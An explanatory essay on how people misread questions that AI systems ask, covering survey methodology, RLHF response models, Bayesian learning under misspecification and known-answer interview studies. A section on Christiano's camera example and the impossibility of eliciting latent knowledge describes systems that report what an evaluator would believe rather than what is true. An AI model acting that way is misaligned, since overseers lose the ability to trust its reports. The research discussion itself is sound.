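# When people answer a different question from the one an AI system meant to ask

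## From a machine's query to a person's answer

AI systems learn a good deal from people's answers. A company that trains a chatbot pays raters to pick the better of two replies, and an assistant that lacks some fact about its user may ask for it. The system then adjusts itself as though the person had answered the intended question. Often the person has, but people also answer a different question, usually in good faith, because the wording allowed another reading. Survey researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Machine learning researchers have given it less attention. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticize the field for continually refining how it processes human feedback while seldom checking what the feedback measures.

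Suppose a budgeting assistant sorts a household's spending into the categories of an official US survey, which doesn't count lamps as household furniture. The assistant asks its user, Kelly, "Did you buy any household furniture last month?" Kelly bought a floor lamp, thinks of it as furniture, and answers yes. The assistant records a furniture purchase that, by its own definition, never took place, even though Kelly didn't lie, forget or rush. The assistant is invented, but the same confusion can arise in real interviews. *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) describes telephone interviews staged with professional interviewers, in which one respondent asked whether a lamp counts. The interviewer said no. The strictest rules of survey practice would have forbidden that answer, but would have let her repeat the question or reply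 "whatever it means to you".

Five steps lie between the assistant's gap in knowledge and its mistaken record:

1. The *intended query* is the question as it stands in the system's own model, before anyone puts it into words. Here: did Kelly spend money on anything in this category?
2. The *wording* is the text, or text and pictures, that reaches the person.
3. The *reading* is the question the person takes the wording to ask, and answers.
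4. The *answer* is what comes back, here a plain yes.
5. The *update* is the change the system makes to its model. It rests on a *response model*, an assumption about how likely each answer is, given the query and what the person wants or believes.

*Semantic drift* is a difference between the intended query and a person's reading of it. The *drift rate* is the share of answers that people gave to a different question.

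### What the system assumes about the answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, runs on comparisons. Raters see two outputs and pick one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r that predicts the picks, and the main system then trains to produce outputs that score well. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

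P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a probability of 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which it does by reducing a penalty. With these scores, a rater who picks A adds −ln 0.73, about 0.31, to the penalty, and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. A reward model is therefore, in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The formula is also the response model, and it has no term for what the rater thought the question was.

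Other systems choose their questions for the information they expect from the answer. A good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict given the fact the system is trying to find. Expected information gain measures this as the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if that fact were known, both in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Twenty Questions, with a language model guessing a famous person. In the paper's illustrative figures, "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80, because the candidates split almost evenly and the answer for each is fairly certain. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because knowing who it is would barely help to predict the answer. The program asks the best-scoring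 question, drops the candidates that conflict with the reply, and repeats. The subtracted term is based on the language model's own guess at how someone would answer for each candidate. If a player has Hugh Laurie in mind, who is one of the candidates, but uses "European" only for people from the Continent, they would answer no, and the program would probably drop the correct candidate.

### Where the question can change

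The meaning of a query can change when the system, or whoever built it, puts the query into words. Kelly's assistant left out the exclusion of lamps at this step, before Kelly had read anything. Some systems repeat this step for every question. OPEN, for example, translates each query it computes into English. In RLHF, people usually write the instructions once and reuse them for thousands of comparisons.

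In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind modern RLHF, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game players from human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Their model treats each comparison as an answer to which clip contains more total reward. The contractors' instructions, which the paper prints in full, told them to select the clip "in which better things happen" and gave a short guide for each task. For a simulated robot called Ant, the guide ranked standing upright first and speed to the right second. This did not quite match the benchmark's reward, which included a separate bonus for staying upright, but training on the human answers clearly beat training on answers computed from the benchmark. The paper credits the instruction about standing upright. A gap between the wording and the official goal therefore does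 not always do harm, though the researchers had chosen this one with some care.

The researchers also met a harder version of the problem. The benchmark's reward functions penalised large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, which nobody can see in a video clip. No instruction could have enabled contractors to judge them, so the researchers removed the penalty from the reward, in effect limiting the query to what the clips could show.

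Outsiders can rarely inspect this step in commercial systems. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for his course on RLHF, Lambert explains that labs and their data vendors agree on detailed rater instructions that normally stay private. OpenAI did release the instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. The document later disappeared, but Lambert recovered a copy.

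A question's meaning can also drift when the person interprets it. People work out what the asker must be after instead of decoding the question word by word. Martin (2006), in *Survey Questionnaire Construction*, a review for the US Census Bureau, writes that they answer the question they think the interviewer intended to ask. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, traces this habit to ordinary conversation. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, he argues that listeners assume everything a speaker offers is relevant, and use the context to interpret an unclear phrase. A puzzled listener can also ask what the speaker meant, but a rater comparing two replies mostly can't, and so relies more on guessing.

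### Understanding, recalling, judging, reporting

A person can understand a question correctly and still give a wrong answer. Survey methodology has a standard way of sorting the possible causes, which the psychologist Roger Tourangeau set out in 1984 in his contribution to Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues' *Background Papers*. A respondent has to understand the question, retrieve the relevant facts from memory, make a judgment if the question calls for one, and select a response, and can go wrong at any of these steps.

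His example is a question about whether the respondent has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. If an interviewer asks it on a Monday, four people who each saw a doctor twelve days earlier, on a Wednesday, could all say no for different reasons. The first takes "the past two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before it, which excludes the visit. The second counts back fourteen days as intended but has forgotten the visit, perhaps because it has merged in memory with a similar one. The third remembers the visit but thinks it was more than two weeks ago; visits that stirred no feeling tend to seem longer ago than those that did. The fourth knows the answer is yes but is too embarrassed to say so. The four recorded answers are identical, but only the first person answered a different question from the one intended.

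A bored respondent can skimp on any of the four operations, so this scheme has no separate place for carelessness. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that will do. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, accepts the theory of satisficing and the conversational approach as useful supplements to the older account, which had neglected motives and social pressures. Martin raises a more basic reservation, that little research has shown respondents actually going through the sequence, and Tourangeau himself acknowledged that some people pick an answer before the interviewer has finished speaking. The four operations are probably safer as a list of things that can go wrong than as a description of how people think, and such a list is enough for telling a misreading from a lie.

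People sometimes understand a question and still answer a different one. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes work by David Gal and Derek Rucker on respondents who get frustrated at what a survey leaves out and use their answers to express what it left out. Gal and Rucker distinguish this from dishonesty, low effort and misinterpretation. A system that takes such an answer at face value makes the same mistake as it would with a misreading, so these answers should count toward the drift rate.

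### Noise, drift and missing opinions

Designers of learning systems have long allowed for some error in people's answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so the predicted probability that the rater picks a given clip never exceeds 95%, however far apart the two clips score. This assumption models noise, in which a rater has a view on the intended question but sometimes presses the wrong key. Such slips make the difference between two outputs less clear without reversing their order, and they average out over enough answers.

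Drift, by contrast, can produce consistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. A rater who always reads it as informative has a real opinion and will give the same answer next month, so no check for inconsistency will detect the problem. Collecting more of the same answers only increases the system's confidence in a preference about something it didn't mean to ask. To detect differences in interpretation, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tools, such as interviews about how raters understood the criteria, or statistical tests of whether an item works differently in different groups.

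Other people have no opinion but answer anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant, so their answers don't reveal a view on the intended question or any other. The political scientist Philip Converse called these answers non-attitudes in the 1960s, after finding that on several issues the same people's replies at different times hardly correlated.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the sorting suggests. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reject the idea that most people hold opinions as specific as survey items. In their model, people have conflicting views on most political issues and answer from whatever comes to mind first. They have something between no opinion and a settled one, and a small change in the question can bring a different consideration to mind.

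Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these cases need different treatment, which adding parameters to a statistical model does not provide. They grant that richer models exist, such as those with separate parameters for each rater, and a sceptic might say that these could account for all the cases as kinds of noise. But the argument for different treatment seems right, particularly for drift. A model with parameters for each rater would fit the "informative" rater very well, but the misreading would look like a difference in taste. Someone might then personalise the chatbot for this rater when they should have rewritten the instruction.

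The cases are hard to separate from answers alone, as an old dispute about invented topics shows. When survey researchers ask about a law or policy that does not exist, some 30% to 50% of respondents typically give an opinion. Converse and others took such answers to be random, the result of mental coin flips. Schwarz disagrees, citing an experiment he ran with Fritz Strack and Michaela Wänke, published in *Semantic and pragmatic aspects of context effects in social and psychological research*. They asked German students for their attitude to an "educational contribution", a phrase with no fixed meaning. Some students had just estimated American tuition fees, and others had estimated the money that the Swedish government pays every student. The second group liked the educational contribution better. When asked afterwards what it was, the students gave definitions that followed the preceding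 question. They had given the question a plausible meaning and answered it on that basis. The experiment fairly convincingly rules out coin flipping for these students, but its design cannot show whether they held the opinion before the questionnaire prompted it.

The follow-up question settled the reading, which the shift in attitudes could not have done. The same is true of any *wording effect*, a change in the answers when the wording changes but the intended query does not. Suppose 80% of raters say yes under one wording and 68% under another. Noise could produce the drop. If the second wording is so tangled that 40% of raters click at random, the share of yes becomes 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68%. Drift could produce it too. If 30% take the second wording to ask something else, and only 40% of them say yes to that, the share is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68%. The share is also 68% if 40% of raters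 have no opinion, and the first wording nudges four in five of them towards yes while the second leaves them evenly split. Somebody who sees only the two percentages can't tell whether to simplify the sentence, redefine a term or drop the question.

In a German survey that Schwarz describes, adults rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points were numbered 0 to 10, 34% placed themselves at the midpoint or below, but when they were numbered −5 to +5, only 13% did. The reason was unclear until later experiments found that people interpreted the same label differently depending on the number beside it. They took "not at all successful" to mean the absence of any notable success when it was next to a 0, and outright failure when it was next to a −5, so changing the numbers changed the question they were answering.

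Raters may be misreading a question even if rewording it doesn't change their answers. Those who understand "helpful" as "informative" will probably do so whether the instruction asks for "the more helpful reply" or "the reply that helps the user most", so their answers to both versions will agree.

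## What theory says a misread question does to learning

Kelly's misreading put one wrong entry in a household budget. When many people respond, the damage can grow or shrink, and a small example is enough to work out which.

Suppose an online shop has changed its checkout page, and a software agent that manages the site has to find out whether payments still go through on the first attempt. It considers two hypotheses. Under S (success), 90% of payments do, and under F (failure), 10% do. The agent asks customers, "Did the checkout work for you?" It means to ask whether the payment went through on the first attempt, but some customers think it is asking whether the page loaded. The page loaded for 80% of them under either hypothesis.

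### Two updates for one answer

Write θ for a hypothesis, a for an answer, q for the intended query and r for the other reading. The agent follows Bayes' rule and computes

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ, q)

In words: multiply each hypothesis's earlier probability by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. The response model supplies the second factor, the likelihood. But a customer who misread the question answered r, so for that customer the update should have been

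P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ, r)

Nobody can tell from a bare "yes" which customer misread. If the drift rate is d, the correct likelihood for an answer of unknown origin is a mixture:

P(a | θ) = (1 − d) × P(a | θ, q) + d × P(a | θ, r)

This assumes a single alternative reading, and that people misread equally often under both hypotheses.

Suppose S and F are equally likely at first, and d is 0.4. The chance of a yes is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86 under S, and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38 under F. After one yes, the probability of S should be 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.38), or about 0.69. The agent ignores misreaders, so it arrives at 0.90. Its error is smaller after a no, when it arrives at 0.10 and the correct probability is 0.18, because misreaders seldom say no.

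### What more answers do

Each yes multiplies the agent's odds on S by nine and each no divides them by nine, so in the long run the agent settles on S if yes is the more common answer and on F if no is. If F is true, the share of yes answers is 0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.8 × d = 0.1 + 0.7d, which passes one half when d passes 4/7, about 57%. The agent eventually finds F if d is below that point, but if d is above it, more answers push the agent further towards S.

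At d = 0.6, for instance, the expected tally from 100 customers is 52 "yes" to 48 "no", and that lead of four moves the agent from even odds to 6,561 to 1 in favour of S. About three times in ten, "no" would still win the majority by chance, and the agent would be just as overconfident about F. With 10,000 customers, a "no" majority is very unlikely. If S is true, however, misreading does no lasting harm at any drift rate, because both groups mostly say "yes".

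The 57% threshold describes the long run, and few systems can wait that long. Suppose the agent stops asking once either hypothesis passes 99%, which takes a lead of three answers. With F true and no misreading, it would wrongly settle on S about once in 730 tries. At d = 0.4, well below the threshold, this happens in 19% of tries. The calculation also assumes that misreadings are independent from one answer to the next. That assumption doesn't hold for an assistant that learns from one user, since someone who misreads a question once will probably misread it again.

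Suppose instead that the misreaders answer at random, with a 50% chance of yes. The share of yes under F becomes 0.1 + 0.4d, which is below one half for every d below 1, so the agent always finds F eventually. It also goes wrong less often before then, settling on S in 4% of tries with the same stopping rule and d = 0.4. A limit on how often people err, such as the one theoretical work on debate places on human judges, is therefore of little use unless we also know which answer, if any, the errors favor.

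Allowing for random error in the response model doesn't prevent drift. If the agent assumed, as Christiano and colleagues did for their raters, that one answer in ten is random, a yes would multiply the odds on S by about six instead of nine, and a no would divide them by the same factor. The agent would approach the wrong conclusion more slowly, but the threshold would still be 4/7.

Programming the agent with the correct mixture does fix this. At d = 0.6 the agent would expect 84% yes under S and 52% under F, so it would conclude F after a long run of answers at 52%. It would need more answers than it would without drift, because each provides only about a sixth as much evidence. But a designer rarely knows the drift rate or how misreaders tend to answer. A 52% share of yes also fits S if 42% of customers read the question in a sense that always gets a no, so the agent can't distinguish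 S from F using the answers alone.

### Settling on the closest hypothesis

The checkout agent illustrates a general theorem. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all wrong still becomes confident in whichever one comes closest to the data. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of an agent that considers only A and B when the truth is C. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to much richer sets of hypotheses and worked out how fast the learner settles on the closest one.

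"Closest" has an exact meaning here. If P is the actual distribution of answers and Q is the distribution that a hypothesis predicts, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

When d = 0.6 and F is true, 52% of the actual answers are yes. The agent expects 90% yes under S and 10% yes under F. The actual answers have a divergence of 0.47 from what it expects under S and 0.56 from what it expects under F, so the agent settles on S, even though S is false. F is true as a claim about payments, but it predicts the answers less well than S because the agent combines it with the wrong response model.

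The theorem also explains why noise did so little harm above, where the agent had only two hypotheses. Suppose there is a third, M, under which half of the payments go through. If F is true, random answering now leads the agent to M once d exceeds about 42%, because the diluted answers look more like M than F. The page-loading misreaders lead it to M from about 24%, but the agent now doesn't reach S until the drift rate is 90%. A finer set of hypotheses therefore makes the agent more likely to make some error, but less likely to make the worst one.

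A learner with a wrong model can still get the right answer to the question that matters. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner fitting a curve can assume the wrong kind of random error and still find the right curve. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) caution in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* that, with complicated sets of hypotheses, convergence on the closest one needs assumptions beyond the usual ones.

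### When the model of the person is wrong

Most formal work on this problem in AI concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which uses people's behavior to infer what they want. The person demonstrates a task instead of answering a worded question, but the system still needs a response model. The usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the person picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value). A larger β means fewer mistakes. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The model can fail in many ways, such as when people plan only a few steps ahead, or judge a clip by its regret when the system assumes they judge its partial return.

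People may also have considered fewer options than the system assumes. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive, flashy packet of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheap packet, which holds more, infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. How someone reads a question can also limit the options they consider. Someone asked for the best restaurant in town may think only of those open tonight.

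Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four simulated grids, each 20 squares by 20, with a goal in one corner and lava to avoid. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from their own set of options. The robot then inferred the person's wishes twice, once assuming the correct set and once assuming a wrong one, and planned a route from each result. They measured how much true reward was lost by using the wrong set, so a negative loss means that the mistake helped. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake.

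| The robot's assumed options, compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra ones added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra ones added | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, others added | No | 2.059 |

The median cost was zero for every kind, because the robot often ended up with an equally good plan. A few very bad results produced the high mean in the last row, and the worst had a cost of 24.7. Such results can happen when the person has only bad routes and picks the least bad, while the robot's list contains nothing worse than that choice. In the paper's illustration, the robot concludes that the person wants long routes and plenty of lava, when the person wants the opposite.

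The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns one kind of mistake into the other and reverses the sign of the cost. The paper uses this symmetry to prove that the expected cost is zero if the person would demonstrate the same route from either set and every pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. The second condition seems unlikely to hold for misread questions. A person who hears a narrower question than the system meant to ask leaves out options that the system counts, and nothing guarantees that the reverse happens equally often.

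A fifth grid tested something close to a misread word. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, because people can take "goal" to mean "end", whereas for the robot the goal was one feature of the grid among several. The best route avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot drew the wrong inference from this and lost 0.666 as a result. The paper tentatively recommends assuming a large set of options, which makes the disastrous combination less likely. The evidence for this comes from toy grids and mostly random sets of options.

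*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated several kinds of irrational behaviour and found that wrongly modelling people as Boltzmann-rational did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond their planning horizon. A robot that models this horizon can allow for it, but one that assumes ordinary noise infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good. The checkout agent is in much the same position, since misreaders stop it from learning correctly only while its response model leaves them out.

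It is less clear whether small errors in the model of the person cause only small errors in the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one result on each side. When actions vary continuously, one can always construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose recorded choices lead to a badly wrong reward. The construction is adversarial, and changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the data. The second theorem rules out such cases with a smoothness condition, roughly that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most a constant times the average divergence between the real person and the model. They found small model errors fairly harmless in simulations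 and with real human demonstrations, but they also describe a simple navigation task that breaks the condition.

When F is true, the checkout agent's response model diverges from the real answers by 0.006 at a drift rate of 5% and by 0.28 at 40%. If the second theorem is a reliable guide, misreadings do little harm to learning when they are occasional but a great deal when they are common.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a system which assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption, while one that assumes Boltzmann rationality tolerates many kinds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that none of the three main models of behaviour is robust to small perturbations in general. Both papers use worst-case standards, so they don't contradict the mild results that Hong and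 colleagues found in practice. But a designer can't assume a system is safe just because its response model is nearly right.

### Questions with no exact counterpart

The shop could have fixed its question by asking, "Did your payment go through on the first attempt?" Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, has argued that some questions may not be fixable this way, because a machine and a person can divide up the world differently. A person thinks of a garden as containing trees. A machine might classify plants by another scheme, or represent objects as parts that merge and separate. Before it could answer "How many trees are there?", it would need to translate its representation of the world into the person's. That translation could be complicated, and it would lose any detail that the person's representation doesn't include.

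Christiano mainly worries that training might produce a machine that bypasses the map. The machine could predict what a camera will show and then work out what a person would conclude from the footage. This gives the right answer as long as the footage is accurate. He imagines two situations, one with a cat in the room and one in which somebody has hacked the camera to play a video of a cat. The machine would report a cat in both situations, even though a correct map would distinguish them.

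The example is a poor illustration of semantic drift, though a good one of deception, because someone who watches the hacked feed and says there is a cat in the room has understood the question but been given false evidence. A system that takes the answer as proof of a cat will be just as wrong as if the person had misread the question, but clearer wording would not fix the error, while a second camera or a walk to the room would help.

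Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this part of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a system robustly capable if, when rewarded for answers an evaluator judges correct, it earns the most reward possible under every change of conditions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system will give the answers that the evaluator believes, not the ones that its own model of the world supports. Even if evaluation in training is perfect, but the evaluator would err in some situation outside it, training that doesn't favor some capable systems over others may still produce a system that gives the answers the evaluator believes. A stable misreading is also a predictable mistake, so by similar reasoning, raters who always take "helpful" to mean "informative" would train a fully capable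 system to be informative.

These theorems do not address the cross-classification problem. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers share one set of variables and that every question picks out exactly one of them. They also ask what an honest answer could mean for a system with no matching variable. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) is one attempt at a theory of that harder case, using formal translations between different ways of dividing up the world.

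Another of Christiano's examples fits the harder case better. Suppose Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill. A machine that tracks bacteria has no obvious way to answer whether she "is sick". In the reverse case, the machine is trying to learn whether Alice carries the bacteria, but the person it asks has never heard of them, so it can only ask whether she is sick. If people would call 60% of carriers sick and 20% of everyone else, a yes still triples the odds that she is a carrier. The answer is weaker evidence because the question has no exact counterpart, but the machine goes wrong only if its response model treats "sick" and "carrier" as the same thing.

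No number of answers can separate two states of the world if people would answer every question they can understand the same way in both. But people can learn new concepts, including bacteria. Christiano himself came to think that missing concepts were probably a manageable problem, reasoning that events people can't understand matter only through consequences they can understand. His argument for untranslatable queries shows that they are possible, but not how common they are. They may be rare for a program like BED-LLM, which writes its candidate questions in English from the start.

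### Choosing the most informative question

Selecting questions by expected information gain is meant to save people's time. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, developed the method for robots that ask people to compare two or more movements. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still builds on this kind of querying, directing the questions at whatever earlier teaching left unclear. But Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that a system that chooses its own data relies on its model twice, first to choose the data and then to interpret it. A wrong response model can therefore lead the system both to choose worse questions and to misinterpret the answers.

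The checkout agent could also ask a second question, "Did you get a confirmation email within a minute?" Everyone reads it as intended, but the answers are weaker evidence, because 75% of customers say yes under S and 25% under F. The agent's response model predicts that the original question will yield 0.53 bits and the email question only 0.19, so the agent always asks the original. If 60% of customers misread the original question, it actually yields 0.09 bits, and when F is true the answers lead the agent to S. Choosing between the two questions by coin toss would have led the agent to F, because the email answers favour F more strongly than the answers to the original question favour S.

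According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), a learner that influences its own data comes to favour the hypotheses closest to the truth given the mix of actions it has taken so far. A system that asks questions can therefore reach a different conclusion if it asks a different mix of them.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect in simulated preference learning. A program chose among 200 questions, each offering a gamble or nothing, to learn how a simulated person values risk. When the program's theory of choice was right, picking the most informative question led to the best available predictions faster than picking at random. When the simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, a more realistic account of how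 people weigh risks, picking the most informative question led to systematically worse predictions than picking at random. This gap tended to be larger when the program's theory fit the person less well. Its size may not carry over to drift, because the errors came from the theory of choice rather than from anyone misreading a question.

Assuming that answers were noisier reduced the penalty but weakened the conclusions drawn from the same data. Tang and colleagues instead changed the selection rule to favour questions that resemble those the system will later face and whose errors are likely to offset the model's own. Their rule beat both random selection and selecting for informativeness alone in three simulated tasks, none of which involved human answers.

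Neither remedy deals directly with the checkout agent's problem. A uniform allowance for noise lowers both questions' scores but still ranks the ambiguous one higher. If the agent had an estimate of how often people misread each question, it could include the mixture in its scores. The ambiguous question would then score 0.09 and the email question 0.19, so the agent would ask about the email.

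## Studies that check answers against the intended meaning

The checkout agent needed an estimate of how often people misread each question. Such estimates are hard to get because in an ordinary survey nobody knows which answers are wrong or why. In a *known-answer study*, the researchers know the correct answer under the intended meaning, so they can count how many people give a different one.

### Fictional cases with a correct answer

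Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad published a laboratory study of this kind in 1997. They took twelve questions from large US government surveys. The agencies had already tested the questions and officially defined the main terms. Census Bureau interviewers telephoned people in a laboratory, who answered for invented characters using receipts, floor plans and job descriptions. Every question had a simple case and a complicated one. For example, when the question was whether Pat had more than one job last week, Pat babysat for one family in the simple case and for several in the complicated one. The official definition counts both as one job. The interviewers had studied the definitions but never saw the cases, so they didn't know the right answers.

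One group of interviewers read each question aloud and left the respondent to interpret it. Another group could also explain the terms in their own words, either on request or whenever they thought the respondent needed it, a technique now known as conversational interviewing. Both groups got almost perfect answers about simple cases. For complicated cases, *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (Conrad and Schober, 2005) reports an accuracy of 28% without explanations and 87% with them. The explanations increased the median interview length from 3.4 minutes to 11.5.

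These errors are close to a pure measure of misreading. Respondents had the facts in front of them, so they didn't have to remember anything, and few people would be embarrassed by a question about somebody else's lamp. Carelessness would have caused errors in the simple cases too. Guessing is harder to rule out. Random guesses would be right on about half of the yes-or-no questions, but some of the twelve questions asked for numbers, so 28% isn't necessarily worse than chance. Still, it suggests that most people had a definite but wrong reading in mind.

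The near-perfect score on simple cases doesn't show that everyone understood the questions, because a respondent who counts lamps as furniture will still answer correctly about an end table. The 72% error rate on complicated cases also reflects the study's design. The researchers based those cases on the fine print of the definitions and made them half of the total.

Schober and colleagues later added three styles in between, with about 22 respondents for each style:

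| When the interviewer could explain | How | Accuracy, complicated cases | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 28% | 3.4 |
| On request | Official script | 59% | 7.8 |
| On request | Own words | 55% | 7.4 |
| On request or unasked | Official script | 66% | 7.6 |
| On request or unasked | Own words | 87% | 11.5 |

Across the five styles, each extra minute was associated with a gain of about seven percentage points. The script had drawbacks. In one transcript, a respondent who asked what "part-time" meant listened to a long official definition of a job and then asked what the question was.

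When Schober and colleagues had eleven interviewers work as usual, with no special instructions about technique, they did little better than the strictest group. Their respondents answered 98% of simple cases correctly and 36% of complicated ones. Ten of the eleven interviewers departed from the script at least once, mostly to ask a follow-up question of their own. When they departed from it on a complicated case, accuracy was 79%. This result is consistent with the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because the interviewers chose when to depart from the script.

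### The same kind of question about real lives

Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, tested whether complicated cases are rare in real households, using 227 people from a national US sample. Interviewers called each person twice, about a week apart, and asked the same ten government questions, five about housing and five about purchases. The agencies had pretested all ten. In the first call, every interviewer kept to the fixed wording. In the second, half of the respondents got the fixed wording again and the other half got a conversational interviewer.

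In the first call, an interviewer asked one respondent how many people lived in the home. The respondent said five, then mentioned a sister at college who was there in the summer. The interviewer couldn't say whether the sister counted. She asked how many people the respondent would say lived there and recorded five. In the second call, a different interviewer explained that the question leaves out people who are away at school. The respondent said "Okay then four," though five had been a good answer to the question as the respondent first understood it.

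The researchers had no records to check the answers against, so they used two indirect measures. The first was how many answers changed between calls. When the second interviewer also used the fixed wording, 11.0% of answers changed, probably because of ordinary slips of memory and reporting. The figure rose to 21.8% when the second interviewer could explain the questions. The difference, about one answer in nine, is the study's closest approximation to a field estimate of how often a misreading altered an answer.

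A changed answer can be a worse one, so the second measure looked at the reasons behind the answers. Anyone who said yes to a purchase question had to list the purchases, and the researchers compared the lists with the official definitions. In the first call, 57% of the listed purchases fit the definitions. The share was also 57% when the second call used fixed wording, but 95% when it was conversational. Some of that improvement may be due to the conversational interviewers, who could discuss with respondents whether a purchase belonged on the list. These interviewers had also told respondents at the start that official definitions might differ from their own, so the study can't separate the effect of this warning from that of the explanations.

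The 57% is the share of listed purchases that fit the intended meaning, not the share of people who read the questions correctly. Interviewers asked for a list only after a yes, so the figure leaves out all the housing questions and everyone who said no, rightly or wrongly. A respondent who lists a sofa and a lamp has one purchase that fits and one that doesn't, but yes is still the right answer. The share of wrong answers could therefore be well below 43%. The share of misreadings could be lower or higher, since the lists don't include people who misunderstood "furniture" but bought nothing all year.

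Under the fixed wording, people's errors were mostly counting purchases that didn't fit the definition. Among people who heard that wording twice, 22 purchase answers changed to yes and 25 to no, which is roughly what noise would produce. With a conversational interviewer, 31 changed to yes and 59 to no. Of the purchases behind the new yes answers, 90% fitted the definition, compared with only 21% of the purchases that people dropped.

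In their 2005 review, Conrad and Schober estimated that about 11% of cases in this survey were complicated, which matches the difference between the two rates of change. That estimate is probably too low. In the laboratory, explanations raised accuracy on complicated cases by 59 percentage points. If explanations worked equally well in phone interviews with real households, about 18% of cases would have to be complicated to produce that many changed answers.

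Some of the misreadings were easy to fix. The survey's question about "expenses for moving" was intended to cover only fees paid to professional movers. Of 139 misunderstandings, 68 concerned people's own travel costs and 62 concerned do-it-yourself moves, such as renting a truck. Conrad and Schober suggest that adding "professional" and ruling out one's own transport would have prevented nearly all of them. The furniture question can't be fixed this way, because respondents' misunderstandings involved 23 of the 26 parts of its definition, and a wording that covered them all would be unbearable to listen to.

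### Who notices

The conversational interviewers told people to ask for clarification if they had any doubt at all. Conrad and Schober transcribed a subsample of the calls and found that respondents in the conversational interviews asked for help on only 6 of 165 questions, or 4%. Interviewers explained something on 143 of the 165, 137 of them without being asked. They often recited the tricky part of the definition straight after reading the question, before the respondent spoke. About three-quarters of the explanations changed no answer, but if interviewers had waited for requests, they would have missed almost all the misunderstandings.

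Laboratory respondents asked for clarification more often, but still in only 47% of complicated cases when they could get an answer. People apparently see no reason to look up a word like "bedroom", and shyness doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In a web version of the experiment, which had no interviewer, respondents could click to see a definition. They did so in 83% of complicated cases when they were told they needed the definitions to understand the questions correctly, but in 23% when they were told only that definitions were available.

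People consult definitions more often when they have something at stake. The 2005 review describes an experiment in which some people answered a survey question about the number of bedrooms in a house, while others needed the same number to look up a rent. Across such tasks, the people looking something up consulted the definitions in 47.7% of complicated cases and the survey respondents in 23.4%. A misunderstanding would have given the first group the wrong rent but would have had no consequences for the second. A paid rater or a user answering an assistant's question probably has a stake somewhere between the two.

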